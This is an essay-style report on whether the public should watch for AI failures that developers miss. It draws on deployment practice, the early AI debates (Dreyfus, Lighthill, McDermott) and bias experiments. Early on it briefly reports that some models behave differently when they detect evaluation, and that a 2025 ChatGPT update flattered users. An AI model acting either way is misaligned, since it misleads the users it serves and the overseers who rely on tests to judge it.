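# Should the public be concerned about AI failures that its developers overlook?

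## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write up doctors' appointments, screen job applicants and help banks decide on loans. About half of American adults now use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. A handful of companies build most of these chatbots, test them and decide when to release them. After release, a system sometimes does something wrong, harmful or useless by the standard of the people it should serve. This report calls any such case a failure.

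People often argue that AI developers are badly placed to spot failures in their own systems. A developer is the company or person that builds an AI system, including the staff who train, test and release it. Developers' money, careers or professional reputations depend on the system appearing to succeed. Those who make this argument conclude that developers overlook failures others can see, and that the public at large should start watching for them. Opponents find this too sweeping. They would leave the watching to the directly affected people, meaning those whom a system harms or makes decisions about, and to the specialists and officials who act for them.

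### How a chatbot reaches its users

Both views depend on what developers do before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Staff train it further on sample answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

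A candidate model then goes through evaluations, which are tests with set questions or tasks. Experienced staff also talk to it and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly test for direct harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of users who keep the old one. If the results look good, everyone gets the new version.

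The developer picks the questions in its own evaluations, and an A/B test of what users like may not measure what is good for them. A newer problem is that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

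1. Developers have a stake in their AI systems.
2. Because of that stake, developers miss some of the systems' failures.
3. Other people can see the failures that developers miss.
4. Therefore a broad public should pay attention to AI now.

In this argument, "a broad public" means people with no direct connection to any particular AI system, who would follow the subject, ask questions about it, and consider it when they vote or buy.

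Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, and evidence could disprove any of them. Step 4 is a claim about what people ought to do, and it does not follow from the other three alone. It needs a further premise, something like the claim that where outsiders can see failures that developers miss, broad public attention does enough good to justify the time it takes. This premise combines a factual claim that attention gets failures fixed with a value judgement that the fixes are worth the public's time. A person could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion because they think the users who see the failures, backed by competent regulators, are enough.

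Step 1 is hard to dispute, since people who build AI for a living are by definition paid for it. Step 2 is a much stronger claim than it looks, because it is about cause. Developers can miss a failure for reasons unrelated to money. Nobody can foresee every way millions of people will use a chatbot, and a charity with no revenue would face the same problem. So an example of a missed failure, however bad, is not by itself evidence for step 2. We would need some sign that people with a stake miss more failures than comparable people without one.

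Steps 2 and 3 can also both be true, even though they seem close to a contradiction, because a failure that is obvious to a system's users may not be visible to the people who test it. For example, a program that drafts the notes of a medical appointment might tend to garble the instructions when a patient must take a drug on a schedule. The doctor who was in the room can see the mistake at once, but an engineer looking at an average accuracy score cannot. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use this example among others, and argue that users have backgrounds and knowledge of their own work that central testing lacks.

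Some failures, though, are not visible to any one person affected. Dai and colleagues imagine a bank whose algorithm refuses loans to financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate than to others. Each applicant sees only one refusal, which might have been fair. Only someone who gathers many refusals can see the pattern. Social media gathers some cases by accident, but mainly of failures that make a good post. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and agree with them when it should not have, a tendency known as sycophancy. The results were often funny or alarming and appeared across many kinds of use, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A dull failure that affects a small group is less likely to be noticed this way.

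Step 3 is therefore true of some failures and false of others, and the people who see the failures are usually users or specialists. The conclusion is about the public, a much larger group, most of whom have seen none of them. Most of the disagreement comes from this difference between the two groups.

### Unnoticed, underweighted, undisclosed

The word "miss" in step 2 poses another difficulty because a developer can fail to act openly on a failure in three ways.

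The developer may not have noticed the failure. Suppose a company sells a program that marks arithmetic homework, and the program marks correct answers wrong whenever a pupil writes a decimal comma, as children in much of Europe do. Nobody at the company knows, because all its test questions use decimal points. The company needs more information, which it could get from broader tests or from a channel through which teachers can report what they see. Dai and colleagues propose that somebody should collect such reports over time, group them and act on the patterns. Their model is the American reporting system for vaccine side effects, where one report proves little but an unusual number of similar ones prompts an investigation.

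A developer may also know about a failure but underweight it. Suppose a tester warns that a travel chatbot sometimes invents the time of the last train home, and the product manager postpones the repair until after the launch because customers rate the chatbot highly. More reports would not help much, since the company already knows about the problem and has decided to wait. The remedy has to change the decision, for instance through a rule that certain failures block a release, or by letting someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date make the final decision. The ChatGPT update was partly such a case. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers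 are good. Companies can also underweight the problems that users report after release. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, a few participants said that they had tried to report harm to the companies and had met deflection, blame or silence.

Finally, the failure may be undisclosed. Suppose the maker of a hiring program finds in a private trial that it marks down anyone whose work history has a gap for illness. The company keeps selling it and tells neither the employers nor the applicants. It has the information and may even have weighed it correctly. This case calls for a duty to disclose, or protection for an employee who does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, writes that his company came to favour such laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and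 report critical incidents. He reasoned that nobody yet knew what form the gravest risks would take, so more detailed rules might miss them. Amodei has a stake in the matter, but the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball reach a similar position from outside the company. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quotes them as saying that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public, and even many experts, do not know what developers are building.

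The boundaries are not always sharp, because a company consists of many people, and the executive who approves a release may not know of a failure that a tester has noticed. Whether a developer knew of a failure and whether it told anyone are questions of fact, even if the answers are hard to establish, but saying that it gave the failure *too little* weight requires a judgment about how much weight was due. The product manager with the train times might defend the choice.

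Step 2 covers unnoticed failures and, if read loosely, underweighted ones, but it does not cover undisclosed failures, because the developer already knows about them. Step 3 also tends not to hold for undisclosed failures, since outsiders often cannot see what a company keeps to itself. If broad attention helps against concealment, it must do so in another way, such as through voters' support for a disclosure law.

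### Attention, concern and thinking that AI is bad

Asking whether the public "should be concerned" about AI conflates attention, concern and disapproval. Attention means following a subject and asking about it, while concern means worrying about it. People can do either without believing that AI is bad on the whole, just as a parent may worry about a child's new school and still think it is a good one.

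Attention to a threat can change without a change in concern about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, measuring attention to various threats and worry about them in the United States, Italy and China. As the pandemic took hold, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

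Awareness of AI and concern about it are both high in the United States. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that the share of adults who have heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. In the latest Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was about twice as large as the second.

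In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, adults who had heard a lot about AI were about as pessimistic as those who had heard only a little, somewhat more hopeful, and half as likely to be unsure. Of those who had heard a lot, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 20% a positive one, compared with 41% and 13% of those who had heard only a little. These figures don't suggest that people grow hostile as they learn more, but they can't establish how learning about AI affects opinion, because people who like AI may also seek out news of it. Worrying about AI is also not the same as rejecting it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and they are hopeful about scientific advances but fear for jobs.

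Step 4 requires only that people pay attention. High levels of concern in a poll do not show that they are doing so, since someone can worry about AI without following it, and an enthusiast can pay all the attention required.

### Who argues for broad attention

Max Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, made the case for public concern in his December 2022 article there, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*. He argues that a few entrepreneurs and engineers now decide how AI gets built, and that if everyone else stays out of it, they will decide how the technology changes everyone's life. He adds that society spends far too little on safety. One estimate he cites put funding for work on keeping AI under human control at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, compared with $153 billion of corporate investment in AI.

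This argument differs from the four-step one. Roser holds that insiders do understand how powerful the technology is becoming. Refuting step 2 would not weaken his case for public attention, because even if developers noticed every failure and published it promptly, a well-informed few would still be choosing for everyone else.

Josh Collinsworth, a web developer, comes nearer to step 2. In *AI optimism is a class privilege*, Collinsworth (2025) asks why colleagues who look at the same technology are much less troubled by it, and answers that they picture themselves among those who gain from it and never among those it harms. He argues that to be optimistic about AI, people have to feel safe from layoffs, fraud, faked images, a mental breakdown that a chatbot makes worse, and the data centre at the edge of town. A junior programmer or an illustrator cannot feel that safe.

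Collinsworth's essay is about enthusiasts in general, whether or not they build anything, and it proposes no particular action for the broad public. It adds a second reason why people might overlook failures, which is that the failures affect someone else. Collinsworth offers this as a personal view and gives no figures on who the optimists are. Pew's figures partly fit it. Among upper-income adults, 34% expect AI to affect them personally for the better, twice the share among lower-income adults. Yet even upper-income adults are more negative than positive about AI's effect on society as a whole, by 33% to 23%, so being well off does not reliably make people optimistic.

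Others have called for wider attention for different reasons. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares the present to the early years of public argument over climate change, and complains that those who should be warning others are ignoring the problem. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that people who already campaign against corporate concentration or economic injustice must also take on the AI industry, partly because its systems are becoming more opaque to the people they affect. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, sees a wide gap in beliefs and priorities between an AI elite and everyone else, and thinks that decision makers seldom listen to what the public knows from experience. But she also asks which public is meant. Chatbot users, poll respondents and people who come forward with complaints will raise different concerns.

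### The case for leaving it to those affected

The rival view starts from the premise that public attention is limited. Attention to one threat seems to reduce attention to others, as Sisco and colleagues found for the pandemic and climate change. A citizen who spends an hour on AI in general can't spend it on a school board or a water supply, where they might know more and achieve more.

Most people are also poorly equipped to judge the matter. Pew Research Center reports that only 18% of American adults are highly confident in using a chatbot, and about half do not use one. Confidence in using a tool is a crude measure of the ability to judge it. A better sign may be what people first think of when they hear "artificial intelligence". Chatbots lead, with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction, with 8%. Programs that decide on loans or benefits are not among Pew's named categories.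 A public with that picture of AI would probably focus on the wrong systems, and would raise many false alarms (reports of failures that did not happen or do not matter).

The people directly affected by a failure have both the knowledge and the motive to pursue it. The doctor knows what the patient said, and the refused applicant knows her own finances and has reason to keep pursuing the matter after a stranger would lose interest. If such people can report what they see to a specialist who can find the pattern and an official who can compel a repair, it is not obvious what the wider public would add.

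This view therefore depends on the applicant being able to tell that a program wronged her, and on the officials being willing to act. It also fits a loan algorithm, which decides about a definite set of people whom one could in principle list, better than a chatbot that half the adult population uses. The chatbot doesn't decide about a definite set of people, and those it directly affects are largely the same people as the broad public.

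## How AI researchers dealt with failure from 1965 to 1976

The complaint that AI researchers overlook their own failures is almost as old as AI, which became a field of research in the 1950s. The early disputes are a good test of steps 2 and 3 because enough time has passed to see who was right. Researchers then had grants and reputations at stake, though few had a product to sell.

### Dreyfus and the pattern of early success

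In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four forecasts for the next ten years. He said that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also said that a computer would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

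Eight years later, a paper for the American research institute RAND compared such forecasts with the results. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) found that work on games, problem solving and translation had followed the same course. Researchers had an early and dramatic success, either by doing an easy task or by doing a hard one poorly. They predicted much more, then met unexpected difficulties, and progress slowed.

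Chess is the fullest example. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and could beat a beginner. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw described a more elaborate program. They admitted that it still had bugs and that they could not say much about how it behaved, but that same year they announced elsewhere that they had written a program that plays chess. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that machines could give the textbook replies to a master's moves well into the game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. According to Dreyfus, the three kept silent about its losses, and in his next article on chess Simon announced a new program for "highly creative" endgames. The new program considered only lines of play in which every move gave check,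 which made the problem far smaller, but the article did not emphasize this restriction.

Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary for translation by 1954, and many of them thought a working translator was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed this work, later explained why they were wrong. They had quickly solved many easy problems, but the few that remained were very hard. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over ten years, and it mainly produced a better understanding of how complicated language is.

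Researchers could still see such results as progress because of how they defined progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman called it "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon. The climber is nearer the moon, but no amount of climbing will get him there. A researcher who thinks this way may know every fault of a program and still not count any of them as a failure, because he sees each program as a step towards a better one. One program in Feigenbaum and Feldman's anthology answered questions about baseball in a very small vocabulary. The anthology described it as an important first step towards explaining comprehension.

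In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term she traces to Bar-Hillel, and finds it in later claims about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3. But people who called GPT-3 a step had a point, because OpenAI built the first version of ChatGPT on its successors. When a result is new, it is hard to tell whether it is a first step towards the larger goal.

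Most of Dreyfus's evidence came from AI researchers themselves. Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising his programs were still partly or wholly unsolved. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation grim. Dreyfus collected these admissions and set them beside the predictions. He also pointed out that the researchers had fallen short of their own expectations, and that nobody outside the field had demanded too much too soon. In the terms used above, few of these failures were unnoticed, and researchers had mostly underweighted them. The silence about the lost chess games, if Dreyfus tells it fairly, was closer to non-disclosure.

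Dreyfus then argued that there was a limit to what existing computers could do. He said that a chess player first notices a promising part of the board and only then works through the possible moves there. A program has to work through moves from the start, and their number grows very fast. If each side always has 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million for the next six. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and thought that existing computers could handle two. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, a 2018 history of these disputes, lists translation, the recognition of distorted patterns, chess and Go in the other two. Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in those areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only model.

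### How AI researchers received Dreyfus

The response to Dreyfus's paper was hostile. RAND had expected an impartial critic, and the manager who hired him held the paper back before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on what he called garbage. Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a centre of AI research, and recalled that colleagues in the field did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public because he thought the others were behaving childishly.

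Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus believed no algorithm could do a certain thing because he could not imagine how one would do it. This is a good objection to the limit Dreyfus set, but it doesn't defend the unfulfilled forecasts. Papert mentions being told that there was no point in defending Simon, since other people really had made false claims about what AI had achieved. So at least some of the people around Papert agreed with part of the complaint. A junior researcher who also agreed would have had good reason to keep quiet after seeing how Dreyfus was treated.

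### Lighthill's report to the British research council

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It already had specialist advice, but its chairman also wanted an independent opinion to help its non-specialist members, from somebody outside AI who knew research across mathematics, engineering and biology. He chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and corresponding with people in and around the field. The council published his survey with replies to it in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

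Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. Research on practical automation and research that used computers to study the brain had both achieved something, though less than their researchers had hoped. He called the third kind, which lay between these two, building robots. It covered programs and machines that imitated human abilities such as seeing, moving blocks or holding a conversation, without doing a useful job or explaining the brain. He judged that this part was failing, and that without it AI was not a single field.

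Lighthill thought the main cause of failure was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities that Dreyfus had also found in chess. A method that works on a small problem becomes impractical on a large one, and faster computers help very little. The programs that did work relied on detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject. The best chess programs played like an experienced English club amateur, and Lighthill credited even that to the people who had told the programs how to value a position. He described the money spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech as "wholly wasted".

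Lighthill also examined Terry Winograd's program, the success that had most encouraged researchers. It could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and stack them on command. He admired it, but noted that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about that tiny world, and he expected the method to break down in a bigger one.

Like Dreyfus, Lighthill got much of this from insiders. He consulted about fifty people and reported that most researchers in AI and related fields admitted they were disappointed. But others wrote to him in 1972 that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

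The replies to Lighthill disputed his categories more than his facts. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the middle category was basic research with its own aim, finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, made the same point in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* and added some technical corrections. Experiments had shown that a chess program usually goes wrong because it never examines the right line of play, and seldom because it misjudges a position, so Lighthill was wrong to look for the intelligence in how the program judges positions. A specialist would probably not have made that mistake. But McCarthy also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, which confirmed that the difficulty was real. He and Lighthill disagreed about how much it mattered.

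McCarthy concluded that Lighthill's attack on AI had failed, and then listed the field's faults himself. One, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, was publishing the fact that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned from it. He also complained that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions with dates attached and had been wrong. He wanted them to state their hopes more cautiously.

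According to the introduction to the archived *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a large British programme came in 1982. Mitchell describes a similarly negative study for the American Department of Defense, and sharp funding cuts in both countries. The cuts went further than Lighthill's findings justified, since he had supported two of the three kinds of work he identified. A critic can be right about particular failures and still cause a reaction that harms good research as well as bad. The BBC televised a debate about the report, but the funding council that acted on it already controlled the money.

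### McDermott's account from the inside

The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the habits of his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a short and deliberately funny paper. He admitted to having all of these habits himself. He wrote that AI researchers had been defensive in public when critics called them cranks, but in private were proud of their willingness to try strange ideas. He thought the pride was justified but wanted more discipline to go with it, and he described three ways in which researchers fooled themselves.

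The best known is the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers have to name the parts of a program, but the names don't affect how it runs. If a researcher calls the main part UNDERSTAND, they will read that the program is understanding something every time it runs, before the research has shown that it does. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott warns that such a person may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", and recommends calling the part G0034 instead. The researcher would then have to persuade people that G0034 does some of what understanding involves. Steve Shwartz gives the General Problem Solver as an example in *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited*. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave that name to a program whose successes were with puzzles, such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

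McDermott next criticized researchers' faith in ordinary language. Some believed that if the parts of a program could exchange messages in something like English, most of the other problems would disappear. One of his examples is a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. An English speaker can say "the barn" without deciding whether the old and new barns are the same, but a programmer has to decide whether the computer should represent one barn or two, and what happens to the facts about the old one. A program that replies in English is also more impressive in a demonstration than one that prints codes, even when it can do no more, so its builder has less reason to look for what is missing.

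Another habit was to publish descriptions of programs that had not been fully built. McDermott describes a researcher who builds a first version, sees its faults, and then writes as though seeing them were the same as having built the second version. For example, the first version might follow simple stories about restaurants but get lost when a customer leaves without paying. The paper would describe an improved version that could handle such a story, and mention in passing that only a preliminary program is running. Other researchers would then assume the problem had been solved and work on a different one, so nobody would find out whether the improvement worked.

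Failures that a close reader can detect in a published paper still do damage. McDermott said that AI was starving for a few carefully documented failures, because he could learn more from a research paper that explained why a technique did not work than from reading between the lines of a success story. His complaint was about what researchers told one another, and he was not asking the public to watch them.

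Near the end of his paper, McDermott conceded that people in other fields would turn out on inspection to have "equally bad faults", and that most AI researchers were responsible people who knew the dangers of a difficult subject. He offered this as an article of faith, without evidence. If he was right, the habits he described are ordinary among researchers who hope their ideas will work. That hope can come from a career that depends on success, from curiosity, or from years of effort, and his paper gives no way to tell which.

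### Whose forecasts held up

Dreyfus was right that no computer would be world chess champion or prove an important new theorem by 1967. But that year he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, in a match that Papert had arranged. A bulletin for computer scientists recalled the boy who had beaten the earlier program and added that the machine could beat Dreyfus.

Dreyfus protested that he had never said computers would never play chess. This is partly fair, because his remark that no program could play even amateur chess described the state of things in 1965. The limit he had set on digital computers is harder to defend. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer, and so did Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Deep Blue won mainly by working through enormous numbers of moves, the method Dreyfus had thought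 would never be enough.

Some insiders were also too pessimistic. Marvin Minsky, Greenblatt's adviser, tried to talk him out of the project because he saw little hope of progress in computer chess. Yet at about that time Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. McCarthy, by contrast, bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and lost.

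Simon's forecast about mathematics came true about as late. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Machines have since gone much further. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted that month, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

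Dreyfus was partly right about translation and Go. In 1965 most researchers were relying on explicit rules, and he correctly doubted that rules would be enough. The programs that eventually mastered both tasks were neural networks, which learn from examples and were partly inspired by ideas about the brain. But neural networks run on digital computers, so he was wrong to think that a different kind of machine would be needed.

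Lighthill was more careful and refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. He expected AI to break up within 25 years as its parts joined neighbouring subjects, and something like this happened for a while. Mitchell recalls being advised in 1990 to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications, and writes that machine learning researchers often distinguished their work from AI. The success of neural networks brought the name back into use around 2010.

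McDermott gave one of the better warnings in 1984, when companies were again investing heavily in AI. In a discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he described a "deep unease" among researchers with more than a few years' experience. He asked his audience to imagine that in five years' time self-driving vehicles had failed, start-up companies had closed and funding had collapsed. Mitchell notes that a slump did begin about five years later. McDermott had presented this only as a possibility, but he was well placed to see it because he knew the technology and had watched an earlier round of promises fail.

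This history only partly supports step 3. Insiders usually saw particular failures first because they had built the programs. Dreyfus and Lighthill saw what the failures had in common and took them more seriously than most insiders did, but they relied on what researchers were willing to admit. The broader public would have had little evidence to judge by without Dreyfus and Lighthill.

Being right about a failure did not make anyone good at predicting. The critics did well when they described what programs could not yet do or looked ahead a decade or two, but Dreyfus was wrong when he treated current failures as evidence of permanent limits. The enthusiasts were often right about what machines would eventually do, but wrong by decades about when. Knowing what a system cannot yet do is more useful for deciding whether to worry about AI now in use, because a bad medical summary harms the patient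 today even if next year's model gets it right.

The record is weaker evidence for step 2. Dreyfus and Lighthill had no careers in AI to protect, and they took its failures more seriously than Simon did. But they also differed from Simon in training and in how well they knew the programs, and we remember them partly because they were critics. To find out whether having a career at stake made the difference, researchers would have to give the same evidence to people with and without a stake, as psychologists have done in experiments on biased judgement.

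## How money and career affect what people notice

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an influential experiment on why people in a legal dispute often fail to settle when settling would leave both sides better off. The researchers took a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident, and condensed the testimony to 27 pages. Volunteers worked in pairs, with one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had read the same pages.

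### A lawsuit with two reading orders

Under the rules that *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes, disagreement cost both sides money. The driver began with $10, and every $10,000 of the claim was worth $1, so a settlement of $40,000 moved $4 to the motorcyclist. The pair had 30 minutes, divided into six rounds, and in each round both made an offer at the same time. If the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid 50 cents in imaginary legal fees. Pairs who never agreed had to accept $30,560, the amount a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same file.

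If a pair had settled at once on the judge's figure, the motorcyclist would have taken home $3.06 and the driver $6.94. Pairs that held out to the end got the same award but paid $2.50 each in fees, leaving the motorcyclist with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44.

Before bargaining, both people wrote down what settlement they thought a neutral person would call fair, and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a dollar. After bargaining, they rated 16 arguments from the case, eight for each side, by how important they thought a judge would find them.

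The researchers varied only when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file and made their guesses. Others learned it afterward, just before the bargaining began.

The psychologist Jason Dana reports in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* that the pairs who learned their sides late settled much more often. A conflict of interest arises when a person's own gain may sway a judgement that others rely on. Dana adds that the late group's guesses resembled those of a neutral third party, as one would expect from people who did not yet have a side. In an earlier version of the game, in which everyone knew their side from the start, the motorcyclists expected a substantially larger award than the drivers did. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

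In the earlier version, a combative person might have both expected a big award and refused to compromise, so the guess might not have caused the refusal. Changing the order addresses this, because combative people were as likely to be in one group as in the other. It also addresses the suspicion that people with money at stake simply bargain harder or bluff. By the time the bargaining started, both groups knew their sides and had the same money to win. They differed only in whether they had a side *while they were reading*. The guesses were secret, and people lost money if they guessed wrong, so nobody had a reason to write down a figure they did not believe.

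According to Autor's slides, the hypothesis behind the design is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If so, when testers acquire a stake would matter for a company that tests its own product. A bonus that depends on the launch could affect how a tester reads the first worrying result, long before anyone asks whether to launch.

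### How firm the result is

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. Again fewer pairs settled when people knew their side before reading, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. When they statistically compared the original claim with the possibility of no effect, the results favored no effect. They still call the replication a success because the results point in the same direction as the original and a tightly controlled laboratory could be expected to shrink the difference. A more cautious reading is that the direction is plausible but the size is unknown.

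Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the stake affected settlement entirely through how people weighed the legal arguments. Everyone in the experiment had the same 27 pages, with nothing hidden. They read the awkward facts but gave them too little weight. This result helps distinguish two of the three ways a developer can fail to act on a failure. It is better evidence that a stake leads people to underweight a problem than that it keeps them from seeing it. However, a person who discounts a warning sign at once may never look further and find the failure behind it.

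*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up experiment, found a remedy. It gave the same case to 98 business students in Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades. All of them knew their sides from the start. About half then read a short note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Of the 26 pairs who did not do this, 35% failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who did (4%). The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it.

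The students who wrote the lists had the same stake as the others, so a stake doesn't determine what a person can notice. A fairly small change in procedure can undo much of its effect, at least among students in a half-hour exercise. In the group's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune.

Students arguing mock lawsuits for a few dollars or a grade are in a different position from engineers with careers to protect. Autor lists the subjects' inexperience and the low stakes among the reasons for caution, along with the chance that people behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Experience may not be much protection, however. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, write that earlier research had found both lawyers and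 law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also draws on real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. There the bias appeared in the choice of comparison, since the two sides could disagree about which other school districts were relevant. But that was not an experiment, and a negotiator may name a convenient comparison as a tactic without believing in it.

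### What kind of judgement a stake distorts

A personal stake can influence people's judgment most when they can choose the standard they judge by. Dana describes a study by the psychologist van Avermaet in which people filled in questionnaires and then divided a sum of money between themselves and someone who had already left. Almost all of them sent the other person a share, though they could have kept everything. Those who had worked twice as long and finished twice as much kept about two thirds, in proportion to their work. Those who had worked longer but finished less kept more than half, as did those who had finished more in less time. But those who had done half as much by both measures kept about half. Participants were willing to be fair, but they tended to choose the standard of fairness that gave them the most money.

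People who test AI systems often have to choose what counts as a failure. A crash clearly does, but it is less clear whether a chatbot has failed when it gives a worried patient a correct but frightening answer, or when it summarizes a contract accurately but leaves out one unusual clause. The summary passes if the standard is that every sentence must be true, but fails if a reader must be able to rely on it safely when deciding whether to sign. An honest tester who wants the product to ship may settle on the first standard without noticing that there was a choice.

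Dana cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. In the second case, they look for evidence against the claim. In one experiment that Dana reports, people had to test a logical rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Most people get this puzzle wrong because they look for cards that would confirm the rule. They did better when they did not want to believe the rule, such as when it implied that they would die early.

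Money and career concerns can also make people more likely to notice failures. A developer that expects embarrassing news coverage of a failure has a reason to find it first, and a tester who is paid more for each fault found has a reason to keep looking. People who argue for public concern usually mention only the incentive to see success. Which incentive is stronger depends on who would be blamed for a failure and how soon.

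Money is not the only possible motive for overlooking faults. *Creating Convergence* describes a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched film of a rough football match between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, the other side's supporters counted more fouls than its own supporters did. As far as we know, these students had no money at stake. If loyalty is enough, an unpaid volunteer on an open-source AI project could overlook its faults much as an employee would, and removing financial incentives from testing would leave part of the problem unsolved.

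People are bad at noticing their own bias. Dana reports that 61% of the medical residents in one survey thought that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own practice, while only 16% thought the same of other doctors. Another study followed 20 physicians whom drug companies had sponsored to attend seminars. All but one said beforehand that the seminars would not affect them, but afterwards their hospital used more of the companies' drugs. Dana favours the explanation that we judge others by their situation but judge ourselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal unconscious bias. A sincere claim to be objective is therefore weak evidence, whether it comes from an AI engineer or from a critic who builds a reputation on finding fault with AI.

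### Industry-sponsored studies in medicine

Medicine has a large body of evidence on what happens when companies test products over many years, which experiments with students cannot show. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. The review covered 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

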